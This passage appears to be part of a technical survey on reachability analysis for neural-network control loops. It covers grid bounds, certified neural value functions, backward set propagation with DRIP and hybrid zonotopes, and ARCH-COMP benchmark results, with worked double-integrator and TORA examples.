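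For a car with constant speed and a limited turn rate, a grid of 120³ cells needed 89 rounds. The bounds showed that 56 percent of the cells were safe and 27 percent unsafe, leaving 17 percent undecided. Tabbara and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in every safe cell, and no run broke its bound.

On problems with both a goal to reach and an obstacle to avoid, the method with refinement classified 97.7 percent of the state space for a two-dimensional oscillator, 88.0 percent for a three-dimensional pursuit problem and 94.3 percent for a four-dimensional vehicle. These runs took between 5 and 32 minutes on a laptop. For a five-dimensional vehicle, the method had classified only 11.5 percent when the next refinement exceeded the laptop's 18 gigabytes of memory.

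For discounted goal-reaching problems, Tabbara and colleagues also show that both bounds are within 2La/(1 − γ) of the true value. Here a is half the width of a cell, γ is the discount factor per step, and L is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of the functions that define the obstacle and the goal. This holds if γ times the Lipschitz constant of F is below 1. In 40 test runs, the largest gap between the two bounds was 63 to 73 percent of this limit. The formula doesn't help with pure avoidance, because any discount makes the value of every safe state zero.

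### Deriving the fixed-policy case

The oscillator has no control input, so it already behaves like a closed loop. Tabbara and colleagues don't treat a given neural controller, but that case follows from their formulas in a few steps. Let F_π(x) = F(x, π(x)). Only one action remains at each state, so the maximum over u disappears:

V_low(s) ← min{ l_low(s), min over s′ of V_low(s′) }

V_high(s) ← min{ l_high(s), max over s′ of V_high(s′) }

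Both bounds hold at the start, when k is zero. Suppose that after k rounds they hold for the smallest l over k steps. A state x in cell s moves to F_π(x), which lies in one of the successors of s. The smallest l over k + 1 steps is the smaller of l(x) and the smallest l over k steps from F_π(x), so it lies between the new bounds. By induction, the bounds hold for any number of steps. For a horizon of k steps, the algorithm can stop after k rounds.

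The upper bound no longer needs a finite list of controls, so it can prove that a cell is unsafe under the policy. If there is a disturbance, the successor boxes for V_low must cover every allowed d, but any single disturbance signal is enough for V_high, since the worst one can only lower V further.

The network's steepness now affects the size of the boxes. The Lipschitz constant of F_π can be as large as that of F in the state plus L_π times that of F in the control. If this sum is K, a typical box touches about K + 1 cells in each variable. In four dimensions, a cell then has about 30 successors for K = 1.35 and about 15,000 for K = 10. Any other sound enclosure of the next states would also work, so a verifier that bounds the network over each cell could reduce these numbers.

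### Rounding to whole cells at every step

Suppose a cart moves right at exactly 1 m/s, the cells are 0.1 m wide, and a step lasts 0.01 s. A cart between 0 and 0.1 m will be between 0.01 and 0.11 m one step later, so its possible successors are its own cell and the next. V_low uses the worse successor, here the next cell, and so treats the cart as moving a whole cell per step, or 10 m/s. V_high uses the better one, which amounts to assuming the cart never leaves its cell.

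With steps of 0.25 seconds, the cart ends up between 0.25 and 0.35. The worse successor is now three cells away, which corresponds to 1.2 m/s, and the better one corresponds to 0.8 m/s. Each step adds an error of up to one cell width Δx, and a horizon T has T/ε steps of length ε, so the total error can reach T·Δx/ε. Halving the time step without shrinking the cells doubles this limit. The oscillator's short steps (0.01 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the vehicles) may explain part of its five-minute computation.

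The interpolating solver averages the same two neighbours, so its errors partly cancel and grow only like √(αΔxT). The cell method has no such cancellation because it must allow for the worst case at every step.

Longer steps also make it easier to miss a failure, since a continuous system can enter the failure set and leave it between two steps. Tabbara and colleagues leave continuous time to future work. A simple correction is to subtract L_l·Sε/2 from V_low, where S is the system's highest speed, because every instant is within ε/2 of a step. For the cart, the rounding error and this correction add up to T·Δx/ε + Sε/2. This sum is smallest when ε = √(2TΔx/S), where it equals √(2STΔx). The error again shrinks with the square root of the spacing, but this time the bound is guaranteed and its constant is known.

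### Certificates for learned value functions

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, bound the error of a neural value function without a grid. They use an equivalent form of the equation, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0. When a network V_θ takes the place of V, the left side is no longer exactly zero, and what remains is the residual:

R = ∂V_θ/∂t + min{ 0, H(x, ∇V_θ) }

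If |R| is at most r at every state and time, and V_θ differs from l by at most r₀ at the end of the horizon, then

|V_θ − V| ≤ r₀ + r·(T − t)

For a fixed policy, following one trajectory proves the half of this bound that safety depends on. Since R ≥ −r, V_θ falls at a rate of at most r both along any trajectory, whatever the disturbance, and over time at a fixed state. Consequently, V_θ falls by at most r·(T − t) on a path that follows the trajectory from x to its closest approach and then stays at that state until T. At the end of this path, V_θ is at most l + r₀. V_θ(x, t) therefore exceeds the value of l at the closest approach by at most r₀ + r·(T − t), so the states where V_θ is no larger than this margin include the whole tube.

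The difficult part is proving that the bound on R holds everywhere. Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a solver that searches for a state and time at which the residual is too large and can prove that none exists. If it finds one, they train the network further near that point and try again.

The example system was a point with position and velocity whose acceleration is the control, and the network had a single layer of 16 neurons. The solver proved a total margin of 0.30 in 23 minutes. It found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds, then proved 0.27 after three more minutes of training. A margin of 0.243 took 92 minutes to prove, and further training could not reach 0.219. The initial set was a disc of radius 0.71, and raising the level of its defining function by 0.243 would increase the radius to 0.86. A margin of 0.243 is therefore fairly loose for a two-dimensional system, and larger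 networks make the proofs harder.

### Errors on the safe side only

A missed unsafe state requires V_θ to be too high, so only residuals below zero are dangerous. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, build this asymmetry into training. They start from DeepReach and write the value function as

V_θ = l − (T − t)·softplus(N(x, t))

where N is a network and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. V_θ therefore never exceeds l and equals l at the end of the horizon, whatever the weights. The training then pushes ∂V_θ/∂t + H above a margin m instead of toward zero. A further term stops the network from declaring every state unsafe, as it did when they left out this term and the margin.

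The exact solution of the equation with the margin lies below V by at most m·(T − t). With m = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, this is at most 8 percent of the collision radius in the aircraft example. With the margin, the tube also stays sound under an inaccurate model, as long as the true and modelled Hamiltonians differ by no more than m.

A trained network reaches the margin only approximately. If ∂V_θ/∂t + H is at least −δ everywhere, the states with V_θ ≤ δT contain the true tube. Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random points per system:

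| System | State variables | Points that violate the inequalities, DeepReach / ConDR | Share of state space in the shifted tube, DeepReach / ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 25% / 1% | 11.6% / 9.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute position | 6 | 52% / 3% | 12.9% / 9.4% |
| Three cars | 9 | 49% / 3% | 37.9% / 24.7% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 49% / 3% | 12.4% / 7.1% |

DeepReach needs twice the shift for the same δ, because its V_θ can also exceed l. ConDR's tubes are smaller, which shows that its caution doesn't come from marking more states as unsafe. For the three-variable system, the true tube covers 8.6 percent of the state space, according to a grid solution.

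None of these shifted tubes is a certificate, as Givens and colleagues acknowledge. The sampled δ holds on 99 percent of the domain with 99.9 percent confidence, but the proof requires it to hold at every point. The remaining 1 percent could contain a narrow region with a large violation. In simulated quadrotor flights, 5.2 percent of runs ended in a collision when ConDR was the safety filter, compared with 8.1 percent with DeepReach and 8.5 percent with no filter. Some of the runs that ended in a collision may have started in unsafe states.

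In *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) check one-sided residuals over the whole domain for a system with random noise. They cover the domain with small cells and use interval arithmetic, rounding every bound outward so that rounding errors can't invalidate the proof. With one state variable and time, they needed 202,081 cells for the lower bound and 239,406 for the upper bound to prove that the harmful part of the residual stays below 0.1. At the same resolution, roughly 450 cells per variable, three state variables and time would need about 4×10¹⁰ cells.

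### The policy inside the residual

Because the policy is fixed, H_π is a minimum of functions that are linear in ∇V, so its value at an average of several slopes is at least the average of its values at those slopes. Where a smooth network rounds off a kink in V, its gradient passes through averages of the slopes that meet there. The residual in that region is therefore positive, apart from a small term due to the change in velocity across it, and a positive residual is harmless.

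For ẋ = d with |d| ≤ 0.1 and l = 1 − x², V has a kink at x = 0, where ∂V/∂t is 0.02 one second before the end. A smooth approximation has slope 0 at the kink, so H_π is 0 and the residual is 0.02, however large the network. A two-sided certificate has to allow for this error, but a one-sided certificate does not. With a free control, the maximum over u can make the residual negative at a kink, so smoothing the kink may be unsafe.

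The drawback is that the solver has to reason about the policy network as well as V_θ, because the residual contains the product of ∇V_θ and π(x). Replacing π(x) with command bounds like those of Lin and colleagues, computed over small boxes of states, would avoid this. If the bounds are too wide by e, the residual gets worse by up to e times the slope of V_θ in the direction of the control.

For a steep policy this looks hopeless. In example 2, V has a slope of about 60,000 at the tube's boundary. Keeping the extra residual below 0.1 would require boxes less than 2×10⁻⁷ metres wide. But a one-sided certificate doesn't have to follow V so closely. For positions up to 3 metres, which no cart starting outside the failure set can pass within the two seconds, consider

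W(x) = min{ 1 − x, −2 − 30x } for x ≤ 0, and W(x) = −2 for x > 0

W never exceeds l. It also never falls along a trajectory, because carts to the left of 0 move left, where W is higher, and W is constant to the right of 0. W is therefore a valid lower bound on V. Its slope is at most 30, so boxes about 0.3 millimetres wide would be enough. Its boundary is at −0.067, so using W instead of V gives up less than 7 centimetres of safe track and allows boxes about 2,000 times wider.

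*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) also certifies a safe set for a fixed policy without requiring an accurate V. In discrete time and with this report's sign convention, a function V_θ must meet two conditions wherever it is positive: the state must lie outside the failure set, and V_θ must still be positive one step later. The second condition needs no gradient, but it involves V_θ at both the current state and the state the closed loop reaches one step later. Clement and colleagues replace the loop with a ReLU network and check the conditions by mixed-integer linear programming, which can represent each ReLU exactly as a switch between two linear cases.

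The guarantee assumes that the replacement network matches the real closed loop throughout the certified set. If the network's predicted next state could be off by up to e, the check would have to require V_θ to exceed e times its Lipschitz constant after each step. The steeper V_θ is, the more accurate the network would have to be.

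## The double-integrator benchmark and backward set propagation

Most verifiers that compute backward sets for a loop with a neural network work in discrete time, and they enclose the dangerous states in boxes or polytopes instead of computing a value function. A common test case is the double integrator, a point on a line whose acceleration is the control. With position p, velocity v and a new command u every second, the state one step later is

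p⁺ = p + v + u/2

v⁺ = v + u

These equations are exact if the controller holds each command for the full second. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) uses a policy with two hidden layers of five ReLUs each, trained to imitate a model predictive controller. The system has only two state variables, so simulation can show the true set almost exactly, which makes it possible to measure how much each method overestimates it.

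The verifiers compute backprojection sets. The t-step backprojection set contains the states from which the policy leads the system into the target in exactly t steps. If the target is the failure set, the union of the failure set and the backprojection sets for all steps up to the horizon is the discrete-time version of the backward reachable tube.

### Why the network cannot run in reverse

Forward verifiers push a set of states through the network to get a set of commands. The network can't be inverted to recover the states from the commands, because many states produce the same command. For example, the policy π = −0.5·max(0, v) brakes in proportion to speed when the point moves right and otherwise does nothing, so a command of 0 could come from any position and any velocity at or below zero. Weight matrices can also make a network non-invertible by mapping different inputs to the same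 output.

A Hamilton-Jacobi solver doesn't need to invert the network because it evaluates the network only at known states. Rober and colleagues also avoid inversion, by first finding a bounded region that must contain the backprojection set and then analysing the network forward over that region.

### One backward step with numbers

Let the failure set be 4.5 ≤ p ≤ 5 and −0.25 ≤ v ≤ 0.25, let commands lie between −1 and 1, and let the policy be the one above. The calculation starts by ignoring the policy and asking which states some admissible command could send to the target. Solving the dynamics for the earlier state gives

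v = v⁺ − u and p = p⁺ − v⁺ + u/2

so v lies between −1.25 and 1.25, and p between 3.75 and 5.75. Rober and colleagues call the states that some command sends to the target the backreachable set, and this box encloses it.

Next, the verifier bounds the policy over the box by straight lines, using the ReLU rule from the rover study:

−0.25v − 0.3125 ≤ π ≤ 0

All the constraints are now linear, so four small linear programs find the smallest and largest p and v from which a command between the two lines leads to the target. The largest v occurs when the command brakes as hard as the lower line allows, which gives v⁺ = 0.75v − 0.3125. The target requires v⁺ ≤ 0.25, so v ≤ 0.75. The other three programs give the remaining bounds of the box 4 ≤ p ≤ 5.25, −0.25 ≤ v ≤ 0.75.

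The policy halves any positive velocity, so the true limit is 0.5. At v = 0.75, the lower line allows a command of −0.5, while the policy commands −0.375. The result is still sound because the lines enclose every command the policy gives, but the computed box has an area of 1.25, compared with 0.84 for the tightest possible box. The true set is smaller still, with an area of 0.375, because it is a slanted band that bends at v = 0, where the ReLU switches.

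### How the error grows from step to step

The second step back can use the computed box as its target. The same calculation then gives a largest velocity of 1.57, although the true limit is 1. Starting from the true one-step limit of 0.5 instead of 0.75 gives 1.16. About a quarter of the error at the second step therefore comes from the new relaxation, and the rest comes from the first step.

Part of this growth comes from the closed-loop dynamics rather than the relaxation of the network. If a policy halves the velocity at each forward step, any error in velocity doubles at each backward step. This is the discrete version of Mitchell's warning about loops that pull trajectories together. A larger target also enlarges the backreachable region, and the linear relaxation fits the policy less closely over a larger region.

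Boxes add further error because they can include states that cannot reach the target. The computed one-step box contains the corner p = 5.25, v = 0.75, but no command between −0.5 and 0 takes the point from there to the target, because its next position would be at least 5.75. A state two steps back that leads to this corner would still count as dangerous. Rober and colleagues reduce this error by keeping the constraints of all later steps in each linear program, so that a sequence of states has to end in the original target. Verification researchers call this a symbolic calculation, while a concrete one keeps only the latest box.

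On the benchmark, Rober and colleagues measured error as the area by which the box after five steps exceeded the tightest box around the true set, divided by the area of the tightest box. The concrete method had an error of 24.5, which a second pass with the constraints of all steps reduced to 2.97. Including those constraints during the first pass gave an error of 4.68, but took only 0.84 seconds, compared with 1.43 seconds for the two passes and 0.86 seconds for the concrete method.

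Splitting the backreachable region into pieces also tightens the lines. Rober and colleagues first sample states to estimate where the true set lies, then split the pieces that might extend the computed box farthest beyond it. In about two seconds, this reached the best result their method could give, while a uniform 12 × 12 split had not reached it after five seconds. For a linearized quadrotor with six state variables, a proof of safety took 28 seconds with guided splitting and 1,365 seconds with uniform splitting, which needed 5⁶ = 15,625 pieces. Some error remains no matter how small the pieces are, because a sequence of states can pass through the computed boxes without passing through the true sets.

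The extra work is worthwhile when trajectories split. Rober and colleagues trained a ground-robot policy to drive around a square obstacle, and chose a set of starting positions from which some trajectories pass above the obstacle and others below. A single convex forward set must span both routes, so it covers the obstacle and the safety proof fails. The backward sets stayed near the obstacle and away from the starting set, so the method proved safety in 2.0 seconds. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) had already shown such a case with an earlier version of the method.

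### DRIP: relaxing over a smaller region

The lines in the worked step were loose because they relaxed the policy over velocities up to 1.25, although the first calculation had already ruled out velocities above 0.75. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) uses each result as the region for the next relaxation. In the worked example, this lowers the upper bound on velocity from 0.75 to 0.55, then to 0.512, converging to the true limit of 0.5. The lower line meets the policy at the ends of the region, so the gap closes as the end of the region approaches the true limit. Every round is sound because each region contains the whole backprojection set.

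With boxes and linear programs, more than five rounds brought no further improvement on the benchmark. DRIP therefore also replaces the boxes with polytopes. It bounds each face of the target directly in terms of the earlier state. For the face p⁺ ≤ 5, the lower line for the command gives

p + 0.875v − 0.156 ≤ p⁺ ≤ 5

which is a slanted edge of the new set. The four faces of the worked target give a polygon of area 0.69 in the first round and 0.46 in the second, compared with 1.25 for the first box and 0.375 for the true set.

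DRIP relaxes the network over a polytope instead of a box around it by writing each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners. The matrix of corners then acts as an extra linear layer in front of the network, with the weights as that layer's input.

On the same benchmark and policy, DRIP's error after five steps was 371 times smaller than the original concrete method's, with a similar run time of about 0.3 seconds and no splitting. However, the polytopes can gain faces quickly. Each round adds up to one face for every face of the target, and the result becomes the target for the next step. With five rounds per step, a polytope can have up to 24 faces after the first step and 15,624 after the fifth. Everett and colleagues suggest enclosing the set in a simpler one if the number of faces becomes a problem, but they did not need to in their tests.

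For the ground robot, DRIP proved safety at every future time step, not just over a few steps. After 15 rounds, the computed one-step set lay entirely inside the obstacle, so a robot outside the obstacle is still outside one step later, and the same argument applies at each later step. However, the proof covers only the robot's positions at the sampled times, not its path between them.

### Exact sets with binary variables

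A verifier can represent the two linear pieces of a ReLU exactly instead of enclosing the bend between lines. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) does this for policies in linear systems. A zonotope contains every point c + Gξ, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds linear equations that the entries must satisfy, and some extra entries that can be only −1 or 1. Each choice of these binary entries gives a polytope or the empty set, so the whole set is a union of polytopes and can be non-convex or disconnected.

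A compact encoding of one ReLU appears in a later paper, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*. For velocities between −2 and 2 it becomes

v = 1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ − s and max(0, v) = 1 − ξ₂

with ξ₁ + ξ₃ + s = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − s = 1

where s is −1 or 1. If s = 1, the last equation forces ξ₂ to be 1, so the output is 0 and v ranges from −2 to 0. If s = −1, the equation before it forces ξ₁ to be 1, so v and the output both equal 1 − ξ₂ and range from 0 to 2. The binary variable selects the piece, and nothing is approximated.

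Repeating this layer by layer gives the graph of the network, the set of all pairs (x, u) with u = π(x) over a chosen range of states. The one-step backprojection set consists of the states x in this graph for which Ax + Bu lies in the target set, where A and B are the matrices of the linear dynamics. This condition adds only linear equations, so the result is another hybrid zonotope, which the program computes by assembling matrices. For the policy in the worked example, the two values of s give two parallelograms that meet at v = 0 and have a combined area of exactly 0.375. Each exact set becomes the next target, so no relaxation error builds up.

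The hard part is then checking whether the set contains any starting state. For each number of steps, this check is a mixed-integer linear program over the variables that describe a state in both the starting set and the backprojection set. The program minimizes the largest absolute value among the continuous variables. If this minimum exceeds 1 for every number of steps, the sets don't overlap and the loop is safe over the horizon. If it is at most 1 for some number of steps, at least one starting state leads to failure. An overlap between the starting set and a mere enclosure of the backprojection set would not show whether the loop is safe.

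Zhang and colleagues tested the double integrator with the failure set used above and a policy with hidden layers of 10 and 5 ReLUs, plus two more to limit the command. Assembling the sets for five steps took 0.007 seconds, and solving the mixed-integer programs that proved the loop safe took 0.56 seconds. The boxes from two of the linear-programming methods overlapped the starting set, so those methods could not prove safety.

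Each step adds one binary variable per ReLU, so five steps here give 85 variables and 2⁸⁵ combinations of their values. Most combinations contradict the equations. In a pendulum example with 60 binary variables, only 31 combinations were possible. A solver still has to rule out the others, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs and steps.

In the pendulum example, hybrid zonotopes and the region-by-region algorithm of Vincent and Schwager produced the same sets for 50 steps, but hybrid zonotopes took 0.89 seconds and the older algorithm took 69.8 seconds. These times probably overstate the difference, because the older algorithm lists the polyhedra explicitly, while the hybrid zonotope method leaves finding the non-empty ones for later.

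### Nonlinear dynamics

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they can't represent curved dynamics exactly. In their second paper, Zhang and colleagues enclose the graph of the dynamics in a union of polytopes and combine that union with the graph of the network. They compare two enclosures on a Duffing oscillator, whose only nonlinear term is cubic. One surrounds a piecewise linear curve with a band of constant width. The other, from a tool called OVERT, is tighter because it uses separate upper and lower curves that touch the function at some points, but with ten breakpoints it needs 36 continuous variables instead of 22.

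Refinement also helps here by recomputing the enclosure over a box around the previous backprojection set, where the cubic curve bends less. On the oscillator, one round of refinement gave nearly all the improvement. The method also handles smooth activations such as tanh, but it must then enclose the network's graph as well, so the set is not exact even for linear dynamics.

The error figures in these papers are not directly comparable because the papers define error differently. For the box of area 1.25 in the worked step, the measure used by Rober and colleagues gives 0.48, because it compares the box with the tightest box. Everett and colleagues divide the box's excess area over the true set by the area of the true set, which would give 2.33. Zhang and colleagues divide the same excess by the area of the computed set, which would give 0.70 and can never exceed 1.

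Rober and colleagues handle nonlinear dynamics with OVERT and mixed-integer programs that encode the network exactly. On a nonlinear version of the ground robot, their backward sets revealed a flaw in the policy. The network commanded a heading between 0 and 2π, where both ends of the range mean "right". In the training data, the heading was near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output must pass through π, which means "left", somewhere in between. To the right of the obstacle, that command sends the robot into it. The starting set was to the left of the obstacle, so the proof still succeeded, but a heading range from −π to π would have moved the flaw to that side. A bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant would have spread the change of heading over a wider strip without removing the flaw.

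### Combining forward and backward analysis

Verification can also split the horizon between forward and backward calculations. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, published in March 2026, runs most of the steps forward from the starting set and the last few backward from the failure set. The loop is safe if none of the forward sets touches the failure set and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets. For the backward steps, the paper introduces DRiPy, which extends DRIP's refinement to nonlinear dynamics.

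With a disturbance, safety again depends on the states that may reach the failure set, so the backward sets need to be outer bounds. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, a verifier instead needs an inner bound on the states that must reach the goal. The FABRIC algorithms search for a box of candidate states and accept it only if a forward calculation shows that every state in it reaches the goal.

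The table gives the results for each test system's medium-sized policy. The volumes and the first pair of times refer to an outer set five steps back. HyBReach-MILP is the mixed-integer method of Rober and colleagues.

| System | State variables | Volume, HyBReach-MILP / DRiPy | Time, HyBReach-MILP / DRiPy | Time for safety check, forward only / combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 0.139 / 0.041 | 1.1 s / 5.2 s | 2.2 s / 6.6 s |
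| Unicycle car | 4 | 1,700 / 42 | 4,981 s / 125 s | 1,158 s / 260 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 373,000 / 125 | 1,903 s / 1,060 s | 5,823 s / 3,459 s |

The large differences in volume are partly due to the 900-second time limit on each solver call. HyBReach-MILP often reached this limit, and its volumes then come from the looser bounds it had proved by then.

The combined strategy was more than four times faster than forward analysis for the car, but slower for the easy cart problem. The safety-check times make it look somewhat faster than it is, because a forward run checks both safety and arrival at the goal, while the combined strategy needs a separate run for each. With both checks included, it was still about twice as fast for the medium car policy, but took nearly twice as long as forward analysis for the aircraft. The split between forward and backward steps was set by hand, with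 only three of the car's 50 steps and two of the aircraft's ten run backward.

### The same plant in continuous time

If the double integrator applies its policy at every instant, it obeys ṗ = v and v̇ = π(p, v). The equation from the first section becomes

min{ ∂V/∂t + v·∂V/∂p + π(p, v)·∂V/∂v, l − V } = 0, with V(p, v, T) = l(p, v)

The function l = max(|p − 4.75|, |v|) − 0.25 is suitable for the failure set used above because it is zero or negative exactly on that set.

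None of the papers cited in this section reports a Hamilton-Jacobi solution for this loop, so they offer no measured comparison. Rober and colleagues say that existing tools for loops without neural networks could not analyse loops with them. However, Gupta and Hwang had already solved the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for such loops in 2020, and a grid for the double integrator with 101 nodes per variable would have only about 10,000 nodes.

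The solution would differ from the backprojection sets even if both were computed exactly, because the two models describe different loops. The discrete model holds the command fixed for one second, so the policy −0.5·max(0, v) halves a positive velocity every second. A point can therefore start with a velocity of up to 0.5 and be at or below 0.25 one second later. In continuous time the braking weakens as the point slows, so the velocity falls only by a factor of exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 in one second, and the highest starting velocity that meets the same condition is 0.41.

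The discrete model also leaves out what happens between samples. Suppose the point is at p = 4.6 with v = 0.5 and the policy commands an acceleration of −1. One second later, the point is back at 4.6 with v = −0.5. Both samples are outside the failure set, but after half a second the point was inside it, at 4.725 with zero velocity. The starting state is therefore in the continuous-time tube but not in the one-step backprojection set. A half-step margin like the one in the previous section would cover such cases, but with one-second steps it would widen the failure set's velocity range from ±0.25 to ±0.75.

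To isolate the effect of the method, both calculations should use the same time model. A value function also exists for the sampled loop:

V_k(x) = min{ l(x), V_{k+1}(F_π(x)) }

where F_π(x) is the state one step later and V equals l at the last step. The states with V₀ ≤ 0 are exactly the failure set and the backprojection sets combined. A program that stores this function on a grid has the same target as DRIP and the hybrid zonotopes, so any remaining differences come from the method.

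ReLUs affect the two approaches differently. On the grid, a bend in the policy affects the result only through interpolation between nodes, and adding neurons makes each evaluation only slightly slower. In set propagation, every ReLU that might switch within the region adds either a gap between two bounding lines or a binary variable. The linear programs and DRIP can only overestimate the dangerous set, and the hybrid zonotopes reproduce it exactly for linear dynamics and ReLU policies. Interpolated grid values can err either way, so proving that a state is safe requires the cell bounds or margins from the previous section. However, V also gives the smallest value of l along the trajectory, while a backprojection set shows only whether the trajectory enters the target.

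## Competition benchmarks, and the two approaches compared

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification software, tests set-propagation tools on harder control loops than the double integrator. One of its categories covers plants (the systems to be controlled) with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the eighth round of this category, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The organizers call the competition friendly and do not rank the tools.

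The table shows one version of each benchmark and the results of three tools. "Proved" means the tool proved the required property for the whole initial set, and "disproved" means it found a violation. A dash means the tool's results do not include the benchmark.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s |
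| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.4 s | proved, 0.001 s |
| Cart with rotating arm (TORA), ReLU network | 4 | 20 | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 66 s |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 50 | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | 20 | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
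| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | – | undecided |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | proved for a smaller initial set, 227 s | undecided | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | disproved, 6.8 s | disproved, 6.1 s | disproved, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |

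The verdicts barely changed between 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with the same 12 benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV. The main change in 2026 was that JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several benchmarks.

The number of state variables does not predict a benchmark's difficulty well. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, while no tool solved the four-variable docking problem. In that benchmark, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches another craft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear limit, but the initial set probably contributes too. At the corner of that set nearest the other craft, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s, which leaves a margin of less than 0.01 m/s. JuliaReach did prove safety for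 half the range of starting velocities, which raises the margin at that corner to about 0.2 m/s.

The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. For the navigation benchmark, the organizers supplied a standard network and a second one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the required property for the second network in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster than for the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the second. This is probably because training on sets favours networks whose output varies little between nearby states.

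### One sampling period of forward propagation

The TORA benchmark shows how the tools work. A cart on a spring carries a rotating arm. The cart has position x₁ and velocity x₂, the arm has angle x₃ and angular velocity x₄, and the command u is the arm's angular acceleration:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = u

At the start, x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.7, x₂ between −0.7 and −0.6, x₃ between −0.4 and −0.3, and x₄ between 0.5 and 0.6. The ReLU network computes u once per second, and all four variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.

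The first step is to bound the network's output over this box. Suppose a verifier proves u lies between −0.5 and −0.3. The controller holds its command for the full second, so the arm moves like the double integrator. One second later, x₄ is between 0 and 0.3, and x₃ is between −0.15 and 0.15.

During this one second, x₃ stays between −0.4 and 0.15, so the term 0.1 sin x₃ stays between −0.039 and 0.015. Without that term, the cart's state (x₁, x₂) would rotate around the origin by one radian. Adding the term's largest possible effects puts x₁ between −0.283 and −0.120, and x₂ between −1.000 and −0.817.

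The tool must also check the motion between samples. Here (x₁, x₂) stays within 1.03 of the origin, and x₃ and x₄ stay between −0.4 and 0.6, so the first second is safe. The next second starts from the new box. If all 20 rounds pass, the loop is safe for every starting state in the initial box.

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar recursion for linear plants and bounds each step with a semidefinite program. It computes outer bounds because the exact sets are generally intractable to compute.

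The calculation above is cautious because it allows every command between −0.5 and −0.3 at every state in the box. This can make a stable loop look unstable. For example, in the loop x⁺ = x + u, the policy u = −0.5x halves x at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1 and the tool records only that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the next interval runs from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed interval reaches ±58, while the true one has shrunk to ±0.001.

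In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) avoid most of this error by bounding the network's output with linear functions of the state, which preserve the link between state and command. In the example, these bounds would coincide with the policy, so the result would be exact. Their linear programs are looser than the semidefinite programs of Hu and colleagues but much faster, which leaves time to split the initial set. With splitting, the method reduced the overestimation tenfold in half the time.

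### The wrapping effect

Even with exact bounds on the network, repeatedly enclosing a set in a box can make the computed set far too large. Suppose a square rotates by 45 degrees per step. After one step, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If the tool rotates that box and encloses it again, the width grows by another factor of √2. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Verification researchers call this the wrapping effect.

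Shorter steps make the width grow more over a full turn. Each step that rotates by an angle φ multiplies the width by cos φ + sin φ. A full turn in steps of 10 degrees multiplies it by about 200, and this factor approaches exp(2π), about 535, as the steps get smaller.

In TORA, the cart's position and velocity rotate by one radian per second, apart from a small term due to the arm. Enclosing them in a box every second therefore multiplies the width by cos 1 + sin 1 ≈ 1.38 each time. After 12 seconds, a box that began 0.1 wide is wider than the safe range, and after 20 seconds it is about 64 wide. Splitting the initial set makes the initial boxes narrower, but each still grows by the same factor.

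The competition tools use sets that can rotate with the motion. A zonotope rotates exactly, because a linear map only changes its matrix. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also be curved and non-convex. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach track the plant's state with Taylor models, each a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. Even so, JuliaReach had to split TORA's initial set into 240 boxes for the ReLU network.

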